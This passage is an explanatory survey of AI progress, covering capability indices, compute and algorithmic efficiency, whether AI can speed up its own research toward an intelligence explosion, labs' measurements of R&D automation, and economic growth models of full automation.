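Ho and colleagues fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests, finding the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best matched the real scores. This method can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models link their tests. Epoch AI scales the published index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI studies.

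Cunningham and colleagues use Epoch AI's data to relate the index to compute. They find that it rises by about 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute. If better methods count the same as more compute, then

change in ECI ≈ 6.5 × ln(new effective compute / old effective compute).

Ten times the effective compute adds 6.5 × 2.30, or about 15 points. The gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8 is 16 points, which by this formula would take about twelve times the effective compute. The formula doesn't separate how much of that came from chips and how much from better methods.

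Each doubling adds about 4.5 points wherever a developer starts, so each further point costs more than the last. If methods and chip prices stayed fixed, a developer that had spent $100 million on a training run would have to spend $1 billion on one to gain 15 points, and $10 billion to gain another 15.

The slope may overstate the effect of compute, because models with more compute are usually also newer, with better methods and data. The actual pace of progress offers a rough check. Ho and colleagues find that the best models gained 0.55 units a year on their original scale, or roughly 13 to 16 points on the published one. If training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, the formula predicts nearly 18 points. With tenfold efficiency growth it predicts 25, which is clearly too many. So either efficiency is growing more slowly than Epoch AI's best guess, or recent training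 runs have grown less than fivefold a year, or the slope of 6.5 is too high.

A single score also doesn't show each model's strengths and weaknesses. Claude models do better on a programming test than the formula predicts and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models do better than predicted on images. A high score doesn't guarantee useful work either. In November 2026 Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its office. None of them met the standard it expects of an employee, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the two highest ECI scores.

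### If spending slows

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, ask how much AI progress would slow if growth in compute slowed. They measure capability by time horizon, a metric from the research group METR. A model with a one-hour horizon at 50% reliability succeeds half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months, and compute grew at a steady exponential rate.

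Their model has two parts. The time horizon depends on effective compute, and methods improve through experiments, which also need compute. Because compute enters twice, a slowdown hurts twice: training runs grow more slowly, and so does the efficiency of the methods. After some algebra the result is simple:

growth rate of time horizon = c × growth rate of compute,

where c is a constant taken from past data. Suppose a lab's compute has been quadrupling every year and now only doubles. Its exponential growth rate has halved, so the time horizon would double every 14 months instead of every seven.

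The constant c is only constant if multiplying compute by a given factor multiplies the horizon by the same amount at every scale. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family use nearly the same methods and differ mainly in size, so compute is almost the only thing that varies. When they plotted horizon against compute on logarithmic scales, they got roughly straight lines with similar slopes. A single shared slope explained 91% of the variation, and 95% after they corrected for how well each model's training data matched its size. The lines flattened slightly at the highest levels of compute, and Whitfill and colleagues don't consider two families decisive.

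The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, in which growth stays near its past rate until about 2028 and then slows. This slowdown delays the forecast arrival of a one-month horizon at 50% reliability from 2029 to 2033, and at 80% reliability by seven years. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them must happen during the slow period.

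These dates need updating because Ho and colleagues' trend for the best models implies a doubling every four to five months, which would bring both the original and delayed dates forward. The length of the delay depends on a bigger assumption, that only experimental compute, not researchers' labor, limits progress. Whitfill and colleagues point out that this assumption rules out AI speeding up its own development without more compute, a possibility the next section examines. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper on time horizons, predicts a milder slowdown from limits on compute, partly offset by extra investment in better methods.

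But financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in compute, as Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's expansion.

### Ideas that only pay off at scale

The amount of missing compute that better methods could replace depends on where past gains came from. According to an influential estimate, language model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the inventions responsible. They removed improvements one at a time from a small modern model and measured how much more compute it then needed to do equally well. Most of the improvements saved less than half the compute. All of them together, including the change of basic design described below, gave less than a tenfold gain, and other inventions from the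 literature contributed less than another factor of ten. At small scale, they could therefore explain at most a 100-fold gain out of the estimated 22,000-fold.

Next they trained models at a range of sizes and found that switching from LSTMs to Transformers matters more at larger scale. LSTMs read text one word at a time, and Transformers are the design behind today's chatbots. A Transformer needed about an eighth of the compute of an LSTM to reach a modest level of accuracy, but only a twenty-ninth to reach a higher one. A better rule for dividing compute between a bigger model and more training data also matters more in large runs. Extrapolated to 2023 compute levels, all the changes together give a 3,360-fold gain. The switch to Transformers accounts for a factor of 352 and the new rule for another 3.7, which leaves a factor of less than three for everything else.

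If this is right, some of what looked like a steady flow of new ideas was really a few old ideas becoming more valuable as budgets grew. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with the formula

C = min(A, T) × T,

where C is capability, A the quality of the methods and T training compute. Take T = 100. Raising A from 10 to 100 lifts capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A again to 1,000 adds nothing until the developer buys more compute. In such a world a cut in spending would also waste good ideas, and a small lab with brilliant researchers would gain less from them than a rich one.

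The evidence for this is suggestive but limited. Epoch AI objects that the experiments stop at about 10¹⁸ operations, while the conclusions are extrapolated to 10²³, a hundred thousand times as many. The experiments also leave out most gains from better data and from post-training, the later stages of training that turn a text predictor into a useful assistant. Epoch AI adds that models improved in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

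Researchers may also have found large-scale methods because they were looking for them. Cunningham and colleagues note that a lab that expects ten times the compute next year has little reason to perfect small training runs. If compute stopped growing, labs would have a reason to do so, but nobody knows how many improvements they would find.

### What money cannot readily buy

Money can buy a lot of data. Surge AI, which supplies training data, had more than $1 billion in revenue by August 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data and on simulated tasks for models to practice on. But some of the gains come only once, since filtering junk out of the same web text a second time does little. Good practice tasks also need a reliable way to mark the answers. A computer program is easy to mark because it either runs or doesn't, but a plan to reorganize a hospital is much harder because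 the result may take years to show.

Research judgment is scarcer. Most research compute goes to experiments, so a lab's progress depends heavily on which ones it picks. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up around a third of the cost of developing a model, and other estimates that staff at leading labs has been growing two- to threefold a year. But more people don't necessarily make better choices. Meta owned about a tenth of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, more than OpenAI rented, and had offered top researchers enormous pay, yet in May 2026 Epoch AI still described it as trying to catch up. Meta is an imperfect test, since much of its compute runs its advertising and feeds. No one knows how well extra compute can substitute for good researchers, and Cunningham and colleagues call the one attempt to measure this inconclusive.

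Labs also can't easily use money to save time. A richer lab can run more experiments at once, but it can't start those that depend on results it doesn't have yet. If each round takes three weeks, a team gets through about 17 rounds a year whether it runs five experiments in each or fifty. Extra chips can shorten a round, but only up to a point, because people still have to study the results and decide what to try next. Epoch AI thinks time limited the size of GPT-5's final training run, because a larger run would have taken longer to prepare and OpenAI, with rivals close behind, chose not to wait.

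## Whether AI can speed up its own development

AI models now do part of the work in each round of AI research, including writing code, starting experiments, looking for bugs and reading the results. This creates a loop in which a better algorithm lets a lab train a more capable model on the same chips, and that model helps find the next algorithm. The loop already runs at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but it is much less clear whether it is strong enough to keep AI progress speeding up without extra staff or chips.

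The main obstacle is that good ideas get harder to find, so each improvement tends to take more work than the last. Cunningham and colleagues point out that industries from farming to semiconductors have needed more and more research to keep progress steady. AI therefore has to add more to research every year, or progress slows.

### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues express the condition as a product of three elasticities. Acceleration sustains itself if

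r × e × c > 1.

- r, the return to research, is the percentage growth in algorithmic efficiency for each 1% growth in research effort. Effort covers everything a lab puts into finding better methods: researchers, compute for experiments and compute for running AI assistants.
- e, the response of effort to capability, is how much more research a lab gets done when its AI improves while its staff and chips stay the same.
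- c, the response of capability to efficiency, is how much a model improves when methods improve and training compute stays the same.

Suppose a lab finds a method that raises efficiency by 1%. This makes its next model better, and the better model adds to the lab's research effort, which raises efficiency again. If this second gain is also 1%, progress continues at a steady pace. If it is 0.5%, progress slows unless the lab adds people or chips. If it is more than 1%, progress accelerates.

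Past growth rates give an estimate of r. If efficiency and effort both triple every year, then r = ln 3 / ln 3 = 1. This estimate already accounts for ideas getting harder to find, because it divides the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of the effort needed to achieve it.

### Putting numbers into the condition

Cunningham and colleagues set c at 6.5, the number of points the Epoch Capabilities Index rises for each one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of effective compute. With r = 1, the condition becomes 1 × 6.5 × e > 1, so e must be above 0.154. This means each extra index point must raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research 15% more productive.

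Nobody has measured e directly. In a survey, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. As of February 2025, studies had not clearly found any speed-up. Cunningham and colleagues compare this change with a gain of 16 index points, though the match is loose because that gain is measured up to Claude Opus 4.8, not Mythos Preview. If the speed-up is spread evenly over those points, e = ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.087, or about 9% per point. The product is then 1 × 0.087 × 6.5 ≈ 0.56, well short of one. For the product to reach one, the speed-up over those 16 points would have had to be nearly twelvefold.

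In a year when efficiency triples, better methods add about seven index points. Each point raises research effort by 9%, so seven points multiply it by about 1.9. That falls short of the tripling in effort that labs needed to make this progress, so they still have to supply the rest by hiring people and buying chips.

Both growth rates behind r are uncertain. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimate that efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, which is 6.3-fold growth a year. If effort still only triples each year, the threshold falls to about 9%, almost exactly the rough estimate of e. But effort has probably grown faster, which raises the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that the share of its research compute going to AI coding work grew 100-fold in six months. Nobody outside the labs knows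 how much this added to total effort, so the fivefold rate below is only an illustration.

| Efficiency growth per year | Effort growth per year | r | Extra effort needed per index point | Product if e is 0.087 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 3× | 1.00 | 15% | 0.56 |
| 6.3× | 3× | 1.68 | 9% | 0.95 |
| 6.3× | 5× | 1.15 | 13% | 0.65 |
| 10× | 3× | 2.10 | 7% | 1.18 |
| 10× | 5× | 1.43 | 11% | 0.81 |

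The rows with tenfold efficiency growth are probably too generous, because tenfold growth and a c of 6.5 together don't fit the index's actual rise.

The fourfold speed-up is also doubtful. When METR (2026) surveyed technical workers, the median answer was that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, even though they felt three times as fast. People often use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, so gains in speed tend to exceed gains in value. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticized the company's staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and noted that such questions are hard to answer accurately.

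Even if the fourfold figure is accurate, it covers only people's work, and research also needs compute. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts the labor speed-up needed to double the overall pace of AI progress at about fivefold. Anthropic's estimate implies that a roughly fortyfold speed-up is needed. If total research effort had doubled over the 16 points instead of quadrupling, the product in the top row would be only 0.28.

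But an average over 16 points hides any recent change. If the whole fourfold speed-up had come with the last eight points, e would be about 17% for those points and the product would be above one. Cunningham and colleagues think e is rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

### If AI did all the research

Chan and colleagues consider the case where AI can do every research task. Doubling efficiency would then double the number of AI researchers a lab could run on the same chips. Research effort would grow in proportion to efficiency, so acceleration would depend only on whether r exceeds one.

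The workforce of AI researchers could be very large from the start. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10¹³ tokens (the words and word fragments that models read and write) a day. A model uses roughly 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a researcher one working day, so the chips could do the work of about 20 million researchers. That figure could be too high or too low by a factor of ten.

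To see how fast progress would go, they use a standard equation from growth economics:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is efficiency and E is the research workforce. The exponent λ measures how much a larger workforce speeds up progress, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and r = λ/β. Averaged across three fields of AI, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, and each doubling of efficiency takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast as today after about 17 months.

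A λ of 1.40 is hard to believe because it implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, even though researchers duplicate some of each other's work. As Ord explains, growth models normally cap λ at 1 for this reason. With the same return and a λ of 1, the 17 months become 23.

Estimates of the return vary widely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects several. Forethought, a research institute that has studied how fast and large an intelligence explosion might be, has a central estimate of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimate the return for language models and computer vision, and Ege Erdil and colleagues estimate it for computer chess. The table below puts these returns into the equation, with λ = 1 and a first doubling that takes 4.5 months.

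| Estimate | r | Time until progress is ten times as fast | Efficiency gain by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought, top of range | 3.6 | 10 months | 24× |
| Ho and Whitfill, language models | 1.89 | 15 months | 130× |
| Ho and Whitfill, computer vision | 1.26 | 2.5 years | 70,000× |
| Forethought, central | 1.2 | 3 years | 1,000,000× |
| Tadepalli, central | 1.07 | 7.6 years | 10¹⁵× |
| Erdil and colleagues, chess | 0.83 | Never | – |
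| Forethought, bottom of range | 0.4 | Never | – |

A return only slightly above one meets the condition but may make little practical difference. At Forethought's central estimate, efficiency would have to improve a millionfold before progress became ten times as fast, and nobody knows whether that much improvement is possible. The estimates may also be too high. Chan and colleagues warn that they come from years when compute was growing quickly, so some of the gains credited to better methods may have come from more chips.

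### If AI did most of the research

Tadepalli drops the assumption of full automation and finds that AI has to become both more efficient, so that the same chips can run more AI researchers, and able to do more kinds of research task. Efficiency alone isn't enough because the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. New abilities alone aren't enough either, since a fixed number of chips has to cover more and more tasks.

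Each kind of improvement has its own return, and both returns must exceed one. Tadepalli divides efficiency growth of 0.92 a year by research staff growth of 0.86, which gives a return of 1.07. The central estimate for capability is 3.45, based on METR's time horizons and on how research work divides between short and long tasks. Each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needs people.

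Tadepalli then drew 200,000 random combinations of the inputs from their plausible ranges, and both returns exceeded one in 49% of them. Tadepalli cautions that this is not the probability of an explosion, and the model leaves out any shortage of compute for experiments or training, which would make an explosion less likely. More usefully, the return on efficiency was the lower of the two in 80% of the draws. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth, but in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Efficiency growth is also the input that researchers know least about.

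### How short the loop can get

If Chan and colleagues' equation runs for 19 months instead of 17, efficiency becomes infinite. They don't expect this, and note that the equation breaks down at such speeds. Ord traces the problem to the time needed to complete the loop once, which he calls the generation time.

Suppose the first loop takes two years, the second one year, the third six months and so on. Infinitely many loops then fit into four years, and if each one doubles efficiency, efficiency becomes infinite. If no loop can take less than a month, at most 48 fit into four years, and efficiency stays finite however large each gain is. Progress can still be faster than exponential if each loop brings a bigger percentage gain than the last.

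In Chan and colleagues' calculation, the ninth doubling takes about two weeks, but large training runs can take three months or more. If every improvement had to wait for a new training run, each new model would have to be about 64 times as efficient as the one before to keep that pace. Labs can avoid some of the wait by improving an existing model with more post-training, and more efficient training also shortens the runs. They say it is unclear how much either can help.

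Ord thinks progress in an explosion would probably speed up at first, as AI took over more of the work and the loop got shorter. Once the loop could get no shorter, progress would settle into a steady but much faster exponential, then level off as AI approached some limit of its methods, hardware or data. Ord also warns against reading too much into any single estimate of the condition. A product above one today is evidence for an explosion, but the elasticities can change, and the measurements are too noisy to show whether a product close to one is above or below it.

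### Too few experiments

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. If a lab had a million researchers but no more chips for experiments than it has now, most of them might have little to do. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how well research labor can replace compute, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024.

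They looked at how the labs responded as compute became cheaper relative to researchers' pay. A lab that can easily replace researchers with compute should shift strongly toward compute. Their measure, the elasticity of substitution, is the percentage rise in compute per employee when pay rises by 1% relative to the price of compute. If the elasticity is above one, more labor can make up for a lack of compute, but if it is below one, compute eventually holds research back.

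Whitfill and Wu's first model puts the elasticity of substitution between research labor and compute at 2.58, so extra AI labor could largely make up for missing compute. Their second model counts experiments close in size to the largest training runs. These runs grew so fast that the price of each such experiment rose faster than researchers' pay, even as computing got cheaper. This model gives an elasticity of −0.10, which is impossible in theory but not statistically different from zero. If the elasticity is zero, extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments, and an intelligence explosion would require ideas to get easier to find over time. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, because human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion.

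The data cannot show which model is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every lab always used a third as much compute for research as for training. An estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues suggests that OpenAI used closer to nine times as much for research as for training in 2024. The wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio stayed constant, because the error would shift every observation equally. But if the true ratio changed over the decade, Whitfill and Wu's second estimate could be badly wrong.

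Whether AI can speed up its own development depends largely on how well small experiments predict large ones. If a test at a thousandth of full size is good enough, a lab can run a thousand times as many. Researchers already extrapolate from small models, and AI might get better at it. But some methods, such as the Transformer, show most of their advantage only at large scale.

### Easy gains first

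AI will probably help with some parts of model training much more than others, which could produce a burst of progress that soon ends. Cunningham and colleagues call such a burst a "growth spurt". Suppose a training run has two stages that each use half the compute, and AI cuts the compute needed for one of them by a factor of 100. The whole run then needs 50.5% of the original compute, so it is only about twice as efficient, and further improvements to that stage can save almost nothing.

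Some improvements also have a low ceiling. If code already uses half of a chip's capacity, better programming can at most double its speed.

METR had AI agents (models that work through a task in many steps) try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Human contributors need roughly $2,500 of labor for each 1% of speed-up. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress leveled off after a few thousand dollars of spending. This result comes from a single run on one task, and better models may get further before their progress levels off.

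### Progress in some skills and not others

The condition depends only on the skills that help AI research. AI could therefore improve at those skills at an accelerating rate while barely getting better at, say, managing a hospital. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one.

AI learns fastest where a computer can check the answer, as it often can in programming, mathematics and tests of new training methods. Ord suggests that even unlimited compute might not make today's kind of AI good at tasks with no clear way to score the answers.

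Progress limited to AI research could still help other fields. An AI that only improves training methods might discover a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, which would help where data are scarce.

### What the labs have measured

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published figures on how much of their research AI now does. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research organization was using 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human labor. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay. These figures measure use, so eight hours of agent time spent on a dead end still count as a full workday. Researchers were also running more experiments each than at any time since January 2025, but OpenAI's compute had grown a lot over the same period.

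OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July. People still had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote.

Anthropic instead sorted its model research into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time it takes, and rated how far AI had automated it, according to Tadepalli. Chan and colleagues report that the share of work AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic has not published the task list or the individual ratings, so outsiders can't check them. AI also wrote more than 80% of the company's approved code by May 2026, up from a few percent in January 2025, but that doesn't necessarily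 mean the company made more progress.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* distinguishes engineering, such as writing code and overseeing training runs, from research. There is less evidence on research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic test that compared research decisions by Claude models and human researchers. Mythos Preview did better than the humans 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models from 2025.

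None of these figures measures the pace of progress. The best estimate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, compute and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

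Estimates of the speedup are very uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a main estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

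METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, but thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. Progress has sped up for other reasons before. Epoch AI's index began growing nearly twice as fast in April 2024, according to its *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, around when labs started developing reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

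Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which is met when progress is twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much and AI is a plausible cause. The company has said it may soon meet this threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues from METR's findings that it already has. A separate METR assessment, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

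Labs have kept adding staff and chips, so a doubled pace does not show that the acceleration is self-sustaining. The doubling does suggest that e has risen. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that labs measure e and the effect of scarce compute more directly by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and experimental compute and comparing their progress. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

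## How capable AI would raise economic growth and pay for more AI

Faster AI research benefits the rest of the economy only when people use the results to produce more goods and services. Economists usually model production with three inputs: capital, labor and ideas. Capital means machines, buildings and other equipment, and ideas means everything people know about how to use them. A standard formula is

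Y = A × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3)

where Y is output, A is the level of ideas, K is capital and L is labor. The exponents are elasticities, and they roughly match the shares of income that go to owners of capital and to workers.

Doubling the capital multiplies output by only 2^(1/3), or about 1.26, because the same number of people must run twice as many machines. Doubling the number of people as well doubles output, but twice as many people then share it. But everyone can use the same idea at once. In this model, income per person keeps growing only if ideas keep improving, and it grows 1.5 times as fast as ideas improve because a richer economy also buys more machines.

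The Stanford economist Charles Jones notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that US growth has been stable at roughly 2% a year for 150 years. He observes that electricity, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet apparently never changed that long-run rate (quoted in Conversable Economist, *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least*, 2026). Perhaps growth would have slowed without them. In that case AI might be the next invention that keeps it at 2%, a possibility Jones calls pessimistic.

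### When machines can do all the work

Companies can manufacture capital, but they can't manufacture people. If machines could do every job, including building and repairing machines, this difference would disappear and a company could add workers by buying them. Output would then depend on capital alone:

Y = B × K

B is the yearly output from each dollar of capital. An extra machine no longer has to wait for someone to run it, so doubling the capital doubles output. The economy's growth rate is

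growth = share of output reinvested × B − share of capital that wears out.

Full automation doesn't guarantee fast growth, as the table shows for an economy where 5% of capital wears out each year.

| Output per dollar of capital | Share reinvested | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| $0.40 | 20% | 3% |
| $1.00 | 20% | 15% |
| $1.00 | 35% | 30% |

The top row uses figures for the present US economy from *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026). It gives 3% growth, about the rate at which total output already grows in their model. Growth rises only if machines produce more per dollar or their owners reinvest more, and both are plausible. A robot that costs one year's wages and does one person's work would produce output worth its price in a year, which is the $1.00 case.

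Trammell and Korinek review the economic models of full automation and find that in all of them, machines that can do all the work of production, and so make more machines, would raise growth dramatically. Automating research would speed this up but might not be enough by itself, because better ideas help less if people still have to do much of the work of applying them.

Workers would receive a smaller share of income, but their wages could rise or fall. If output rises tenfold while labor's share falls from 60% to 12%, total wages double. If the share falls to 3%, they halve. Partial automation can also raise pay. Jones gives the example of radiologists. There are more of them now than in 2016, when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training them, and they earn more, because the job involves more than reading scans.

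### What makes growth explosive

An economy that grows at a steady 30% meets the usual definition of explosive growth. Some models go further and produce growth that never stops accelerating. Jones and Tonetti illustrate this with a simple equation for income, X, which starts at 1:

dX/dt = g × X^Φ

Here g is the initial growth rate, and the exponent Φ (phi) is the percentage by which each year's gain rises when income is 1% higher. If Φ equals 1, the economy grows at a steady rate. If Φ is below 1, growth slows unless a factor outside the equation, such as a rising population, sustains it. If Φ is above 1, growth accelerates, and income in the equation becomes infinite after 1/((Φ − 1) × g) years. Income in a real economy cannot become infinite, but the date roughly indicates how soon growth would become very fast.

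Jones and Tonetti estimate Φ from the history of automation:

Φ ≈ (0.5% + 1.43 × automation rate) / 3%

The 0.5% is the paper's assumption about how fast people get better at their tasks each year, and the 3% is the growth rate of output. The automation rate is how fast the share of tasks that still need people shrinks. In US private business it has been about 1.7% a year, and Φ is 0.95. In the computer industry the rate is about 4%, and Φ is 2.06.

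The historical pace of automation therefore falls just short of the explosive range. With the population growing by 1% a year, growth would climb extremely slowly toward 19%. An economy that automated everything as fast as the computer industry would be well inside the explosive range. If growth starts at 4.2%, the simple equation gives infinite income in about 22 years. In the full simulation, this takes about 40 years because the last tasks that need people hold back the rest.

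Long-run growth also depends on whether machines eventually do every task. If they do, growth explodes. If people must always do 3% of tasks, growth ends up at about 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve. In the simulation based on past automation, growth looks the same in both cases for about 75 years, so growth statistics would not help distinguish them until late in the century.

The weak point in the historical estimates is the automation data, which Jones and Tonetti got by asking ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and judge how many were automated in each year. They call this "heroic measurement". Their main estimate for private business is that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. If ChatGPT's automation rate is twice the true one, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

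### How weak links slow growth down

Jones expects that growth could become explosive, but only slowly, because some tasks are weak links that act as bottlenecks. The best-known example of a weak link is from the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986, despite its excellent engines, because cold weather had made a rubber seal brittle. The economist Michael Kremer built a model of economic development around this idea in 1993.

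As with researchers and compute, how much a weak link matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, here between tasks. Below one, the scarcest task eventually limits output. Suppose the economy has five equally important tasks with an elasticity of one half. Output is then

Y = 5 / (1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂ + 1/Y₃ + 1/Y₄ + 1/Y₅).

Suppose an economy has five tasks, and its output is 5 divided by the sum of the reciprocals of the amounts done of each. With one unit of each task, output is 1. Suppose AI then takes over four of the tasks, or 80% of them, while people still do one unit of the fifth. If AI does ten units of each of its tasks, output is 5/(0.4 + 1), or about 3.6. If it does a hundred units of each, output is about 4.8. Even if the four tasks become free and unlimited, output rises only to 5.

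Jones and Tonetti give the general formula. If tasks that account for a share s of all spending become free, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, then output is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

| What becomes free | Share of spending | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| All cognitive work | 33% | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Four tasks in five | 80% | 2.0 | 5 | 125 |
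| Nineteen tasks in twenty | 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

They use 0.3 as their main estimate of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, and cite another economist's range of 0.4 to 0.5. At 0.3, unlimited free software would make Americans less than 1% richer, and unlimited free cognitive work of every kind would add less than a fifth to GDP. At 0.75, the same cognitive work would more than triple GDP. Much of the disagreement about AI and growth could come from differing assumptions about this elasticity, which nobody has measured for an economy in which AI does most office work.

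Computers are the best historical evidence for weak links. Jones points out that people have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive, since they still have to decide what to calculate. Income from information technology has stayed between about 3% and 4.5% of the US economy since 1985, because prices fell about as fast as use grew. Jones and Tonetti calculate that most US productivity growth since 1950 came from machines taking over more tasks. If companies had automated no new tasks after 1950 while machines kept getting better at the old ones, the country would have lost at least 87% of that growth, or 57% with a lower elasticity.

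### How firm the limit is

The fivefold limit holds only if the people who used to do the automated tasks don't move to the remaining one. If they all moved and were equally good at it, they would do five units of the fifth task and output would be 25. An accountant can't become a nurse in a month, and many would never be as good at it. But over a generation, people choose different careers, so the formula probably understates the long-run gain from automating work that people now do. The formula fits software better, because automating software wouldn't free a large workforce for other tasks.

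Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) argues that weak links will matter less once they are no longer human labor. Companies can build more robots or power plants when those are scarce, but they can't produce more of a nurse's time. The most important unknown is therefore the share of tasks that only people can do, which depends as much on robots as on chatbots. Some limits remain even when human labor is not the weak link. Conversable Economist notes that AI won't create more land or natural resources, and that organizations and politics may be slow to change.

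People may also want other people to do certain work even if a machine could do it. Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks that people will likely still do for decades include running a kindergarten classroom, comforting a patient with dementia through a confused night, and playing professional sports.

Weak links may delay the benefits of AI without delaying its dangers. According to the table above, an AI that is superhuman only at software engineering would add little to GDP, because other tasks would still limit output. But Jones warns that a criminal could use it to hack the financial system or a virology lab, and a failure in one part of the economy can severely damage the whole.

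### How AI's earnings speed up AI

Economic growth can also speed up AI development, because a richer economy, or a richer AI company, can buy more chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy with several fields of research, where progress in one helps the others and higher output pays for more research in all of them. In this model, growth becomes explosive when the technological and economic feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome the rising difficulty of finding new ideas.

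The two feedback loops add up, so together they can accelerate progress even if neither could alone. Suppose a 1% improvement in AI's algorithms makes AI better at research, which leads to a further 0.6% improvement. With only this loop, each improvement is smaller than the last and progress fades. Now suppose the better AI also earns more money, which buys enough extra compute to produce another 0.5%. Each 1% improvement then leads to a further 1.1%, and progress accelerates.

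Cunningham and colleagues write out this condition for AI. With data left out for simplicity, it is

r × e × c + y × t + y × c × r × k > 1.

- r × e × c is the research loop, which came to roughly 0.56 with the figures in the previous section.
- y × t is the loop through training compute. Here y is the percentage growth in output for each point that AI gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and t is how many points more training compute brings.
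- y × c × r × k is the loop through research compute. A company spends its extra money on experiments and AI assistants, which find better algorithms. The new term k is compute's share of research effort.

AI's earnings pay for compute here, so compute no longer counts as an outside input. The formula assumes that extra output brings a proportional increase in compute.

Rough numbers show how strong the money loops have to be. The earlier figures give r = 1 and c = 6.5, and t is also 6.5 if compute counts the same as better methods. If salaries are a third of research costs, k is about two thirds. The condition becomes

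0.56 + 6.5y + 4.3y > 1,

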